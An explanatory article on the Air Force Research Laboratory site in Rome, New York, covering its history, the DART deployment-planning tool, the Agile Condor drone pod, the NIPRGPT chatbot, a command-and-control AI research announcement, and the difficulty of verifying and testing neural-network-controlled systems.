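# Rome, New York and the Air Force Research Laboratory's military AI research

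## The Rome laboratory and the DART planning system

Rome is a city of about 32,000 people in upstate New York, on the Mohawk River northwest of Utica. The US Air Force has run a research laboratory there since 1951, on the site of Griffiss Air Force Base, which closed in the 1990s. The laboratory is one of more than 40 sites of the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), headquartered at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio. The Rome laboratory specialises in command and control, and has worked on AI for military planning since at least the late 1980s.

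Command and control means the people, procedures and computers that commanders use to understand a situation, decide, and direct forces. Colonel John Borky, who took command of the laboratory in 1990, described its business similarly. In his foreword to the official history, Smith and Byrd's *Forty Years of Research and Development at Griffiss Air Force Base* (1992), he wrote of technologies that give commanders "the means to understand a battlefield and employ their forces victoriously". At Rome, command and control has included radar, radio links, intelligence databases and programs that help staff officers write and check plans.

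### History and names

According to Smith and Byrd, Air Force electronics staff from a testing unit in Middletown, Pennsylvania, arrived at Griffiss as early as 1948, before the Air Force had a laboratory there. In July 1950 the Senate Armed Services Committee recommended an Air Force electronics centre at the base, and President Truman signed the bill on 26 September. Watson Laboratories, an electronics research organisation with sites in New Jersey, moved to Rome between 29 November 1950 and 14 February 1951. The Rome Air Development Center opened officially on 12 June 1951.

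The Air Force seems to have chosen Griffiss partly for its space. According to the Griffiss Business and Technology Park's *Griffiss History*, the Air Force turned buildings left over from the Second World War into offices and laboratories. There was also open country nearby for antennas. In its first year the centre had a 325-acre tract at Verona and a 1,205-foot transmission tower at Forestport.

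The laboratory has had four official names, and documents about it are easier to date with the list at hand.

| Name | Period | Event that began it |
|---|---|---|
| Rome Air Development Center | June 1951 to December 1990 | Founding at Griffiss |
| Rome Laboratory | December 1990 to October 1997 | Consolidation of Air Force research into four "super labs" |
| AFRL Information Directorate | October 1997 to April 2026 | Replacement of the super labs by a single laboratory |
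| AFRL Information and Spectrum Warfare Directorate | Since April 2026 | Merger of three AFRL directorates |

The Griffiss park's account dates the first renaming to 1991, but Smith and Byrd, who worked at the laboratory at the time, give December 1990. The later dates come from AFRL's historian, Jeff Duford, whom Wetsig (2022) quotes in *AFRL celebrates unified science and technology enterprise*. He says the Air Force activated AFRL in April 1997 and dissolved the super labs that October. The 1990 consolidation changed Rome less than the other three super labs, because Rome was the only one that did not absorb another laboratory.

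In 1993 a federal base-closure commission wound down Griffiss as an air base, keeping only a minimal runway, run by a contractor, for the Army division at nearby Fort Drum. Two years later the Pentagon proposed closing Rome Laboratory as well. *Appendix M* (1995) to the 1995 commission's report lists this among the proposed closures that the commission rejected, though it did agree to close the runway. The laboratory therefore outlasted the base, and the full title of a Department of Defense Inspector General audit, *Defense Base Realignment and Closure Budget Data* (1996), refers to the "closure" of Griffiss and the "realignment" of the laboratory.

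A coalition of city, county, state and private bodies took over the roads, sewers and policing that the laboratory needed on the closed base. The Air Force and New York State shared the cost of a new $25 million laboratory building. In 2005 the laboratory faced another, smaller threat when the Pentagon recommended moving Rome's sensor research to Ohio.

### What the laboratory does

The laboratory's own scientists do some of the research. In 1991, for example, they were growing three-inch crystals of indium phosphide, a semiconductor material. Companies and universities do much of the rest under contract, with a Rome engineer overseeing each project. The laboratory also buys some finished systems for other parts of the Air Force.

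According to Smith and Byrd, the centre had 3,020 staff at the end of 1952, when it also had to run the air base, and 1,243 in 1989. Wetsig reports that AFRL as a whole had more than 11,500 people in 2022.

The contracting role explains why Rome appears in AI papers from places with no other connection to it. Agreements from its contracting office have numbers beginning FA8750, which researchers cite when they acknowledge their funding, as in papers from the Air Force's AI Accelerator at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The prefix identifies the office that signed the agreement, which is not always the agency that supplied the money. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, has no laboratories of its own and often works through offices like the one in Rome. Reports from the 1990s by the research institute SRI International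 and the technology company BBN list both DARPA and Rome Laboratory as sponsors, with a Rome engineer in charge. DARPA's share of Rome's spending therefore can't be calculated from contract numbers alone.

### The 2026 reorganisation

In April 2026 AFRL merged its Information, Sensors and Directed Energy (lasers and high-power microwaves) directorates into the new Information and Spectrum Warfare Directorate. The merger was part of a redesign that reduced AFRL from eleven organisations to seven. AFRL's *AFRL redesigns for strategic advantage* (2026) calls the redesign its most significant change in nearly 30 years. For Rome, the merger also undid part of an older separation by putting information and sensor research back under one management.

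AFRL said it was reorganising to remove duplicated overhead and get technology into use faster. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRL Restructures amid Pentagon’s Innovation Reform Effort* also connects the redesign to a January memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who complained that several organisations were fighting over the same missions and told the services to reorganise their laboratories. A spokesperson told the magazine that AFRL would judge the new structure mainly by how long a technology takes to mature and how quickly AFRL delivers it to the offices that buy weapons and equipment.

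AFRL promised that the redesign would bring no involuntary job cuts, no relocations and no site closures. This matters to Rome, which has twice had to argue for its laboratory, but the promise covers only the redesign, not future budgets, and it allows voluntary departures. When it announced the merger, AFRL also did not say where the combined directorate's leaders would be based.

### How DART came about

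The Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, or DART, is the best-known AI project in the laboratory's history, but Rome had earlier planning programs. In November 1988 the centre delivered an expert system (a program that applies rules taken from human specialists) for scheduling the Red Flag air combat exercises. According to Smith and Byrd, it cut scheduling time from three days to half an hour. In a January 1989 exercise, a second program, TEMPLAR, halved the time needed to write an air tasking order, the document that assigns aircraft to missions.

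DART was the first demonstration system from a joint planning initiative of DARPA and Rome. According to Tate (1996), in *Smart Planning*, the two ran the initiative from 1989 to 1998 and committed some $66 million to it. It aimed to bring university and company researchers together with military staff, and to test new planning methods on the problems of deploying troops at short notice in a crisis.

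After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United States began moving a large force to Saudi Arabia. US Transportation Command, which had to arrange the ships and aircraft, asked for a usable version of DART as soon as possible. The Rome laboratory managed the DART team. BBN, of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held the DARPA contract, and a second company, SRA, tested the software and wrote the manuals. One engineer each from BBN, SRA and MITRE, a nonprofit that advises the government, wrote the system's final description, *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description* (Berliner, Thacker and McCormack, 1992).

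Accounts of DART often say that the prototype took eight weeks. Smith and Byrd give a shorter time, writing that an operational version was ready "less than a month" after Transportation Command asked for faster work. The two figures may count from different dates. Both are consistent with the documents that Berliner and colleagues list: a statement of how the command would use DART on 30 October 1990, a functional specification on 10 November, and a test report and first user manual on 16 November. Transportation Command and US European Command used DART that winter.

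### How DART tested a transport plan

A deployment plan of this kind is essentially a long table. A medium-sized plan had about 7,000 rows and a large one 40,000. Each row is a "movement requirement", which lists a unit or load of cargo with its weight, origin, dates and the ports it will pass through. The most important dates for testing the plan are the earliest and latest days the load may arrive at the port where it comes off the ship or aircraft.

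Before DART, planners kept these tables on the military's mainframe network and checked them with separate transport models. Changing a plan after seeing a model's results often took days. Berliner and colleagues complained that writing or revising the table could "often take longer than the crisis" the plan was meant for. DART put the table, the editing tools, a map and the models together on one workstation. The target was for a crisis team to analyse three courses of action (candidate plans for the commander) within two hours.

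The planner first specified how many aircraft and ships of each type were available, what each port could handle, and whether the Suez and Panama canals were open. For a quick comparison, DART could then spread each load evenly over the days between its earliest and latest arrival dates, add up the loads, and plot the daily total against what the ships and aircraft could carry.

Suppose that 12,000 tons are due at a port by day 10, and that the available transport can deliver 1,000 tons a day from day 1. Meeting the deadline would require 1,200 tons a day. By the end of day 10 the port has received only 10,000 tons, and the remaining 2,000 take until day 12 to arrive.

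The planner could close the gap exactly by adding enough ships or aircraft to raise the rate to 1,200 tons a day. Alternatively, the commander might accept that the least urgent 2,000 tons will arrive two days late.

Earliest arrival dates can increase the shortfall in a way that comparing total cargo with total transport capacity does not show. Suppose the cargo and transport are the same, but half of the cargo cannot arrive before day 8, perhaps because the port has no room for it. The first 6,000 tons arrive by day 6, the transport stands idle on day 7, and the other 6,000 tons arrive from day 8 to day 13. The shortfall on day 10 is now 3,000 tons.

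Real plans have thousands of such loads competing for the same ships, so DART used a simulation to schedule them. The planner could choose between two models. RAPIDSIM worked through the loads roughly in order of their latest arrival dates and put each on whatever suitable transport would deliver it soonest. The Prototype Feasibility Estimator advanced day by day and had rules for choices such as when a partly loaded ship should sail. In one illustrated setting, a ship left on its first day of loading only if it was at least 98 per cent full, but by day 5 a quarter full was enough. DART then graphed cumulative deliveries against time. The planner could change the plan, rerun the model and compare the results, a cycle that the developers reported took minutes.

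Smith and Byrd give a more modest figure than "days to minutes". They say planners using DART could change and analyse deployment plans about eight times faster than with other automated systems. Both estimates come from people who built or managed DART, and neither comes with a description of the test behind it. The speed did not guarantee a right answer, and Berliner and colleagues cautioned that RAPIDSIM's results depended heavily on the settings the user chose.

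DART was a decision-support system that checked options and left the choice to a person. It did not write plans. As late as December 1992, its developers had not yet added the component that would generate a deployment table from a list of major forces. Other projects in the initiative went further toward generating plans. SRI International's SOCAP program generated courses of action and passed them to DART, which checked whether the transport existed to carry them out.

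### Did DART repay thirty years of AI spending?

DART is famous mostly for the claim that its use in the Gulf War paid back everything the government had spent on AI over 30 years. The claim goes back at least to August 1994, the date of the US Department of Commerce's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*, which Congress had required. In a passage on military uses, the department wrote that DART alone had "reportedly more than offset" DARPA's spending on AI research over three decades. It did not explain in that passage how much DART had saved, how the savings had been calculated, or who had reported them.

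Austin Tate, a planning researcher at the University of Edinburgh, broadened the claim when he introduced the planning initiative's collected papers in 1996. He cited the Commerce report but wrote that DART had repaid all US government investment in AI, not only DARPA's.

The two versions imply very different savings. Federal spending on AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, totaling more than $1 billion over the five years, according to the National Research Council's *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (1999). DARPA's share was at least $600 million, counting both its basic AI research and its Strategic Computing Program, a large 1980s effort to build military applications. Even the narrower claim therefore requires savings of well over $600 million, because it covers another 25 years of spending.

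It is hard to see how planners' time could be worth that much in a single winter. Whoever made the estimate presumably included savings on transport from fuller ships and fewer wasted flights. Calculating those savings requires a guess at what the deployment would have cost without DART. The timing is also a problem, since the deployment had been under way for about three months when the first user manual appeared in mid-November.

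DART drew on AI research, and its developers wrote part of it in Lisp, the field's traditional programming language. But a good part of its improvement over older systems probably came from replacing old computers with new ones rather than from AI. When Berliner and colleagues listed what the older systems lacked, they named modern workstations, standard networks, relational databases and graphical displays.

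The claim could still be true, since moving an army is so expensive that a modest gain in efficiency could save a great deal of money. But no independent check of the figure appears to exist, and Smith and Byrd credit DART only with speed, though they had good reason to advertise such a saving in the laboratory's own history.

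## Three AI projects: a drone pod, a chatbot and battle management

DART helped planners check whether ships and aircraft could carry out a plan. The Rome laboratory's more recent AI projects are quite different, and include a computer that analyses images on board a drone, a chatbot for office work, and a research programme on directing air operations. The drone computer has flown, and about 700,000 people used the chatbot before the Air Force closed it. The research programme still consists largely of a list of things AFRL would like companies to build.

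### Agile Condor

Agile Condor is a pod that hangs under an aircraft and contains a computer powerful enough to analyse the aircraft's sensor data during flight. SRC, a not-for-profit defence research company in Syracuse, developed it for the Information Directorate. Work began in 2015, and SRC delivered the first pod in 2016.

Surveillance drones can collect far more data than they can send. A 2018 SRC white paper, quoted by the defence news site The War Zone, describes the problem. If the drone stores its data, analysts have to wait for it to land. If it transmits the data in flight, the large files use a lot of power and clog the radio link, and analysts may still receive more imagery than they can watch.

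SRC's answer was a process it called "detect and notify". Software on the pod goes through the data, sends operators the objects that seem interesting, and discards imagery in which it finds nothing. For example, a camera that produced video at 5 megabits per second would generate 2.25 gigabytes an hour. If the pod instead sent 200 still images of 100 kilobytes each, the total would be 20 megabytes, less than 1 per cent as much.

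The saving depends on the software correctly identifying which images are empty. If it misses a vehicle, the analysts receive nothing that would alert them to the mistake. They could find the vehicle later only if the pod had kept the recording.

*High-Performance Computing (HPC) and Machine Learning Demonstrated in Flight Using Agile Condor®* (Stokes, Raymond and colleagues, 2018) reports that the laboratory first flew machine learning on the pod in the summer of 2017 and did so again in May 2018. During those flights, two machine learning methods processed the same data from radar, still cameras and video cameras at the same time, so that the researchers could compare them directly. CSIAC, a Pentagon information centre for cybersecurity and computing, calls Agile Condor an airborne "testbed".

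In September 2020 General Atomics, which makes the MQ-9 Reaper drone, announced a later and better-known flight, in which a Reaper carried the pod from Grand Forks, North Dakota. The software worked with video from the drone's visible-light and infrared camera and with images from its synthetic aperture radar. This radar combines echoes from many points along the flight path into one detailed picture, and works at night and through cloud.

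SRC (2021) reported that the pod's software detected, tracked and classified "urban convoys" during the test on a Reaper. SRC also reported a "significant reduction" in the data that the drone had to send, but it gave no figure for the reduction or for how many convoys the software missed or mislabelled.

People still decided what to do with the results, including whether to attack. The Air Force insisted at the time that a person would always be involved in such decisions. But the pod could nominate a target, and it could influence the decision a good deal by selecting which images an operator saw.

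Colonel Brad Boyd, of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told reporters that the pod could also let a Reaper that had lost contact with its operators keep watching its targets until the link came back, rather than flying home. Aviation Today quotes him describing the goal as "essentially autonomous tracking of whatever you want on the battlefield, theoretically". His office was working on the pod with the Air Force and Project Maven, the Pentagon's main effort to analyse drone video with AI.

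Boyd also said that the next year's testing would be classified, and there is much less public information about the pod after 2020. Contract records show that work continued. HigherGov's *Definitive Contract FA875022C0519* records a $14.5 million award to SRC in October 2021 for "Multi-Domain Agile Condor Enhancements". In March 2024 the laboratory added $12.4 million, bringing the total to $26.9 million, and moved the end date from October 2024 to 8 October 2026.

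The extra money was for new hardware and another real-time flight demonstration. It is unclear whether that demonstration has taken place. SRC (2024) described the system as "ground and flight-demonstrated", which does not mean that ordinary Reaper units use it. The Air Force has paid for about a decade of development, but there is no public sign that the pod has become standard equipment.

### NIPRGPT

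NIPRGPT was a chatbot for unclassified military work, named after NIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for unclassified information. The Air Force launched it on 10 June 2024 as part of Dark Saber, a software platform the Information Directorate had developed in Rome. Dark Saber brings together programmers from across the Air Force and Space Force and gives them tools for writing and releasing software quickly.

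By 2024 commercial chatbots were popular, and military leaders worried that staff would paste sensitive information into them. NIPRGPT gave staff an approved alternative for writing letters, background papers and computer code. In the Air Force Research Laboratory's launch statement, chief information officer Alexis Bonnell called the chatbot a "bridge" to use while commercial products were still going through the military's security checks.

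The Air Force also wanted to learn what to buy. "We are not committing to any single model or technology or vendor," its acting chief data and AI officer, Chandra Donelson, said at the launch, according to AFCEA's *Air Force Enables ‘Responsible’ Experimenting With Generative AI*. The Air Force never disclosed which models NIPRGPT ran on, but they reportedly included customised versions of Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude.

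#### Retrieval-augmented generation

The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) describes NIPRGPT as a platform with retrieval-augmented generation, which finds relevant text and gives it to the language model along with the question. On its own, a language model answers from patterns it learned in training, and its training data will not include last week's memo or a manual on a military network.

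The Air Force treats NIPRGPT's architecture as controlled information, but the usual way for a chatbot to answer questions about a user's documents is well known. Software splits the documents into short passages and converts each one into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software converts the question in the same way and finds the passages closest to it, often measuring closeness by the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, treated as vectors. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have little in common. The software then adds the closest passages to the question, and the model writes an answer based on them.

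Suppose a mechanic uploads a 200-page manual and asks how often to inspect a fuel pump. The search picks out the paragraphs on fuel pump inspections, and the model turns them into a short answer. If the system shows those paragraphs, the mechanic can check the answer against them. But the search may return the paragraph for a different pump, and the answer will probably sound just as confident. The FAQ warned that the chatbot could produce false statements and made users responsible for checking its answers.

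#### Limits on data

Users could enter controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. They could not enter classified material, export-controlled technical data, personal information or health records. This must have ruled out a fair amount of ordinary office work, such as a supervisor asking for a better draft of a named subordinate's evaluation.

The FAQ also warned of "classification by compilation," in which harmless facts become sensitive when combined. For example, the travel dates of twenty squadrons could reveal a deployment, even though one squadron's dates may reveal little. Users had no privacy from their employer, since the government could monitor and search anything on the system.

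#### Use, objections and shutdown

More than 80,000 airmen and Space Force members tried NIPRGPT in its first three months, and 700,000 people across the Pentagon had used it by the end, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. These are large numbers for a laboratory experiment, but they include everyone who tried the chatbot and don't show how many used it again or whether it saved them time. According to the launch statement, the experiment was meant to study computing efficiency, use of resources and security compliance, but officials have mostly cited the number of users in public.

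The Army blocked NIPRGPT from its networks in April 2025, citing concerns about cybersecurity and data governance. The Air Force addressed many of the same concerns, without mentioning the Army, in an FAQ it cleared for release that July. It said that the chatbot had formal authority to operate, that independent assessors had examined its security, and that a Pentagon "red team" (specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses) had tested both the infrastructure and the models. The two positions do not necessarily conflict, since the Air Force could be satisfied with its system's security while the Army still objected to its soldiers' data being there.

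Some AI companies had a different complaint, that the Air Force was wasting time and money on its own system when it could use existing commercial ones. The Air Force does not seem to have answered them directly. Apart from Bonnell's point about a bridge, the closest it came was in December 2025, when a spokesperson told DefenseScoop that NIPRGPT was a set of commercial tools that industry and AFRL had integrated together (*Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*).

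If so, the companies' complaint applies more to the software around the models than to the models themselves. The bridge argument also seems reasonable for June 2024, when security approval for the larger commercial tools was still pending. It would have weakened as those tools were approved.

On 9 December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a chatbot service for its whole workforce that began with Google's Gemini. The Air Force had planned to close NIPRGPT during 2026 but then moved the closure up to 31 December 2025, when the current contract ended, which gave users three weeks to move.

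DefenseScoop reported that users would lose their chat histories and workspaces in the move, that their uploaded files would not transfer automatically, and that the Air Force had provided no tool for exporting them. A memo told staff to copy or recreate anything important that existed only in NIPRGPT. It also acknowledged that GenAI.mil might not meet every need.

The Air Force says that data from NIPRGPT helped shape the Pentagon's policy on generative AI and its requirements for later systems. That is plausible, given how many people used it, but difficult for outsiders to check. NIPRGPT did serve as a bridge, as its developers had said it would, operating for 18 months before a commercial product replaced it.

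### The command-and-control announcement

In August 2023 the Air Force Research Laboratory's Rome site published *Artificial Intelligence and Next Generation Distributed Command and Control* (announcement FA8750-23-S-7006). This broad agency announcement, a standing invitation to propose research, stays open until 30 August 2028. A company or university first sends a three-page white paper. If the laboratory likes the idea, it invites a full proposal.

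The laboratory expects to spend about $99 million in all, with most awards between $200,000 and $20 million and lasting up to four years. But it has reserved the right to award nothing, so the estimate is little guide to how much work is under way.

The announcement began with eight technical areas. By the end of 2025 the laboratory had added two and removed one, which covered AI agents for wargames. It added another in 2026, leaving ten open.

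| Purpose | Technical areas |
|---|---|
| Managing and sharing AI components | Adapting AI during a mission (1); common standards and tools (2) |
| Developing AI for command staff | Machine learning that draws on a user's intuition (4); generative AI (6) |
| Operating when forces are dispersed or cut off | Coordinating planning between command posts (7); detecting and locating signals (8); reassigning tasks among autonomous aircraft, or A2M2 (9) |
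| Directing attacks | Decision support for battle managers, or Air RAID (10); planning electronic, cyber, information and physical attacks together (11) |
| Confusing an adversary | Making decisions harder for enemy commanders and their AI (5) |

#### Managing AI during a mission

The laboratory also calls the first area "battle management of AI". Defense Daily's *AFRL Solicits Input on Adaptive Artificial Intelligence and Future Distributed Command and Control* quotes the laboratory's complaint that data scientists build much of the military's AI in pristine "lab-like" environments. A model that works well there may do badly when the weather changes or an enemy tries a new kind of camouflage.

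DefenseScoop (2024) describes the announcement's example, a surveillance drone flying in bad weather. If the drone's image software learned mostly from clear-weather pictures, it may begin to miss vehicles in the rain. The operators can switch to a model that handles rain if they already have one. Otherwise they have to retrain, test and install a model while the mission continues. The announcement calls this sequence an "AI COA", borrowing the military abbreviation for a course of action.

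*Artificial Intelligence and Next Generation Distributed Command and Control*, a summary of the announcement on the contract-tracking site Sweetspot, lists three parts to this work. Two are designing the AI courses of action and producing the models. The third is an "AI common operating picture", presumably a shared display of how each AI component is doing.

Switching models is probably achievable with current methods, but retraining one during a mission looks much harder. Someone would have to label new pictures of vehicles in the rain. A model retrained on a few hundred of them may get worse at recognising vehicles in dry weather, and there would be little time to check whether it had.

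#### Air RAID

Air RAID would be an assistant for battle managers, the officers who direct forces minute by minute. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *AFRL broadens AI research to integrate electronic warfare, cyber, and kinetic battle management*, the software would help them follow thousands of friendly forces, threats and targets at once. It would rank threats, recommend which weapon to use against which target, and check whether each option was feasible.

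Matching weapons to targets is difficult partly because the number of combinations grows fast. If each of ten weapons can go to any of ten targets, there are ten billion possible assignments. Simple rules can also give poor results. Suppose missile A has a 90 per cent chance of destroying a bomber and an 80 per cent chance of destroying a ship, while missile B's chances are 80 and 20 per cent. A rule that picks the best single match first sends A against the bomber and B against the ship, destroying 1.1 targets on average. Swapping the missiles raises the average to 1.6.

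This calculation treats the bomber and the ship as equally important. If the commander considers the bomber more than six times as important as the ship, the original assignment is better. Software can do the arithmetic, but a person has to supply or at least approve the relative values, and the recommendation may depend heavily on them.

#### A2M2

For A2M2, or Autonomous Aerial Mission Manager, the laboratory wants software that lets a team of autonomous aircraft redistribute its tasks when it loses contact with headquarters or when some of the aircraft are shot down. The aircraft would message one another directly and make decisions on board, without a central computer. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Air Force eyes artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning for command and control* (2025) mentions uncrewed jets as one kind of aircraft the software might manage.

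One well-known way to do this is an auction. Suppose four aircraft are each watching a different road and one is lost. The other three calculate how much extra fuel they would need to cover its road, exchange the figures, and give the task to the aircraft that needs the least. This works as long as all three can communicate. If jamming cuts one aircraft off from the other two, it may take the same road that they assign between themselves, and another task may go undone. The software has to handle such cases because the laboratory wants it specifically for when communications are poor.

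#### Planning different kinds of attack together

The eleventh area calls for software that plans electronic attacks (such as jamming), cyberattacks, information operations and physical strikes in one process. Specialists often plan these separately, and their plans can interfere with one another. For example, one team might propose bombing a radar station whose computers another team has hacked to gather intelligence. Plans can also help each other, such as when jamming a radar for ten minutes lets aircraft reach a target with fewer losses.

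The laboratory says it will judge proposed systems partly by whether their plans are better than those that specialists make separately. That is a more demanding test than the published claims for DART, which were mainly about speed. It may be difficult to apply, because the effect of a cyberattack or a false message is much less predictable than what a bomb will do to a building, which planners can estimate fairly well.

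#### Requests and awards

The laboratory has requested Air RAID, A2M2 and the integrated planner. None of the published descriptions includes a test result, though their detail about what each system "would" do can give the impression that the systems already exist.

The laboratory appears to have awarded some money. Defense Daily reported that it had budgeted $40.9 million for awards in fiscal years 2024 and 2025. A copy of *Artificial Intelligence and Next Generation Distributed Command and Control* on the contract-listing site Cleat shows an award of about $1.4 million to BAE Systems, a defence company. GovContractFinder's *Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) will advance (DAF) capabilities in Command and Control* lists another award, for almost $5 million, dated 4 September 2025. Its description closely matches the subject of the announcement but does not establish that the contract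 came from it.

Even if both awards belong to the programme, they total about $6.4 million, or 6 per cent of the $99 million. Other awards may well exist, since contract listings are often incomplete. There seems to be no public record of an award for Air RAID, which is unsurprising because the laboratory added that area only in December 2025. Bennet (2026) reported in *DAF Issues Broad Agency Announcement on AI Application in Next-Generation C2* that the Air Force was still asking for white papers as of July 2026.

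## Verification, human control and the debate over military AI

Before the Air Force could rely on Air RAID or A2M2, it would need evidence that the software does what its designers intended. Engineers verify a system by showing, through proof or testing, that it meets a stated requirement. Verification is fairly routine for a program that follows fixed rules, much harder for one that learned its behaviour from data, and harder still for one that keeps learning while in use. In October 2020 the Rome laboratory opened the Trusted AI Challenge Series, a contest on this problem.

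### The Trusted AI Challenge Series

The Information Directorate organised the Trusted AI Challenge series with the State University of New York and several smaller partners, and the Innovare Advancement Center, next to the laboratory, hosted it. Technical adviser Bryant Wysocki said in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force Partners with academia, industry to host three-part Trusted AI Challenge* (2020) that people increasingly expected intelligent systems to act "with reduced human oversight". The contest was meant to find ways of certifying such systems as safe. More than 600 people watched the opening webinar live, according to GovEvents' *Trusted AI Challenge Series Event 2* (2021).

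The organisers announced the funding at a second event on 29 April 2021. Their call for two-page white papers, the Innovare Advancement Center's *Trusted AI Challenge Series* (2021), had four topics:

- verification of autonomous systems
- trust and joint action between people and AI in analysing digital data
- trust that runs in both directions between people and AI
- certification of trustworthy AI

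The call put the total at about $500,000, in one-year grants of $50,000 to $100,000. GovEvents' notice for the closing event that July, *Trusted AI at Scale*, puts it at up to $925,000. Neither document explains the difference. The sponsors may have found more money after reading the white papers, or the larger figure may include funds that the call left out. The Air Force also planned to award more than $18 million to small businesses at the closing event through a separate competition.

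It is unclear who won. White papers on the verification topic were due on 4 June, and the organisers promised decisions by 18 June. Winners then had 30 days to write a full proposal. They were to present their "challenge solution" in the last week of July, but they can't have had much more than a plan by then, because a year of work still lay ahead.

### Writing a rule that a computer can check

The verification topic was probably the hardest of the four. According to the call, researchers could already prove some basic properties of neural networks, such as that a network never produces a forbidden output. The laboratory wanted proofs about behaviour over time, for example that a system would "avoid hostile areas of the map until ammo is replenished".

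Suppose the system is an armed drone. Linear temporal logic, one of the languages the call recommends, has an operator U, for "until", that suits this rule. Let *h* mean "the drone is in a hostile area" and *r* mean "the drone takes on ammunition". The rule is then

¬*h* U *r*

where ¬ means "not". A flight satisfies the formula if *r* is true at some moment and *h* is false at every moment before it. Here are two short flights.

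| Moment | Flight A | Flight B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safe area | Safe area |
| 1 | Safe area | Hostile area |
| 2 | Safe area, takes on ammunition | Safe area, takes on ammunition |
| 3 | Hostile area | Hostile area |

Flight A satisfies the rule because the drone stays out of hostile areas at moments 0 and 1 and takes on ammunition at moment 2. After that, the rule no longer restricts the drone, so its actions at moment 3 don't matter. Flight B breaks the rule because the drone enters a hostile area at moment 1, before it has resupplied.

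The formula has consequences that its author may not intend. A drone that circles safely forever and never resupplies breaks the rule, because *r* must eventually become true. The formula also covers only the first resupply, so a drone that later runs out again could fly straight back into danger. Applying the rule every time the ammunition runs out would fix this second problem, but drones tend to run out in hostile areas, and a drone that fired its last round there would immediately break the new rule. The rule would also have to allow the drone time to leave.

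### Why neural networks make proof difficult

In a conventional program, this rule might be a few lines of code that block entry to hostile areas while the ammunition counter is at zero. An engineer can find those lines and check every path through them. A neural network has no such lines to check, because its behaviour comes from thousands or millions of numerical weights, most of which affect many different decisions.

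Many networks consist of units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive units, the network reduces to a simple linear formula, which standard methods can check. But fifty units can have up to 2^50 patterns, about a quadrillion, which is too many to check one by one.

Verification programs calculate limits on the output for a whole range of inputs instead of checking the patterns one by one. If the limits are too loose, they divide the range. Suppose the input is between 0 and 1, two units each pass it on unchanged, and the network subtracts one from the other. The output is always 0. But a verifier that treats the units separately calculates only that each lies between 0 and 1, so its limits on the output are −1 and 1, which are too loose to prove that the output stays below 0.6. Dividing the input range in half tightens the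 limits for each half to −0.5 and 0.5, which is enough to prove it.

This needed two pieces because there was one input. Halving the range of each of 100 inputs would give 2^100 pieces, and a camera image has far more than 100 inputs. Good verifiers choose carefully where to divide, and they have improved since the laboratory issued its call, but no known method is fast for every network.

The "until" rule is also hard to verify because each decision changes where the drone is and what its sensors pick up next. The verifier therefore needs a model of the surroundings as well as of the network, and its limits tend to get looser with every step. If the drone keeps learning, its weights change, and a proof about the old weights may no longer apply. The proof also depends on an accurate map, so if an enemy moves a missile launcher overnight, the drone can obey the rule and still fly into range.

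For a rule this simple, engineers may do better to put a small conventional program between the network and the controls to reject any move into a hostile area before resupply. They then have to verify only that program. This approach helps much less with a requirement such as "identify the vehicle correctly", because nobody can write a short program that checks the answer.

### What testing can establish

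Testing is the alternative to proof, and the call also asked for test methods that give "statistical guarantees on performance". Suppose a drone completes 300 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of it passing all 300 would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9 per cent. The testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent.

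As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate is three divided by the number of trials, provided none of them fail. Showing a failure rate below one in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the limit from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

These figures apply only to conditions like those in the trials. If the drone's software missed 40 per cent of vehicles under a certain kind of netting, and no trial included that netting, the 300 clean results would not reveal the weakness. An enemy who discovered it would put netting on every vehicle. In its call, the laboratory mentions two other problems: bad behaviour may appear only after a long or complicated series of events, and an autonomous system may behave differently when testers repeat the same trial.

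*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft law that would require the Pentagon's operational test office to check that autonomous weapons work "against adaptive adversaries". The Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

### The DASH experiments

Some of the most useful public evidence on AI in battle management comes from the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, a series of three Air Force experiments in Las Vegas in 2025. The team behind the Advanced Battle Management System, the Air Force's programme for connecting its command-and-control systems, led the series. The Rome laboratory did not run it, but AFRL took part through its 711th Human Performance Wing, which collected data on the operators' performance and workload.

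The second experiment, in the summer, is the most relevant to Rome because it dealt with the same task as Air RAID, matching weapons to targets. Six company teams and one military team watched battle managers work without AI, then had two weeks to build software to help with the work. The organisers then compared crews using the software with crews working without it.

In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude said the software produced ten courses of action in roughly eight seconds, while the human crews produced three in 16 minutes.

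*Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, from the Department of War (the Pentagon's new name), instead reports 30 times as many options. It adds that two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. The figures in the two accounts presumably measure different things. The number hardly matters beyond a certain point, since no crew could read 300 options for one target.

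The quality of the software's recommendations is harder to judge, because the Department of War describes its accuracy as on par with that of people but gives no error rate for the human crews. The department mentions one case in which a single adjustment "would have raised" the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90.

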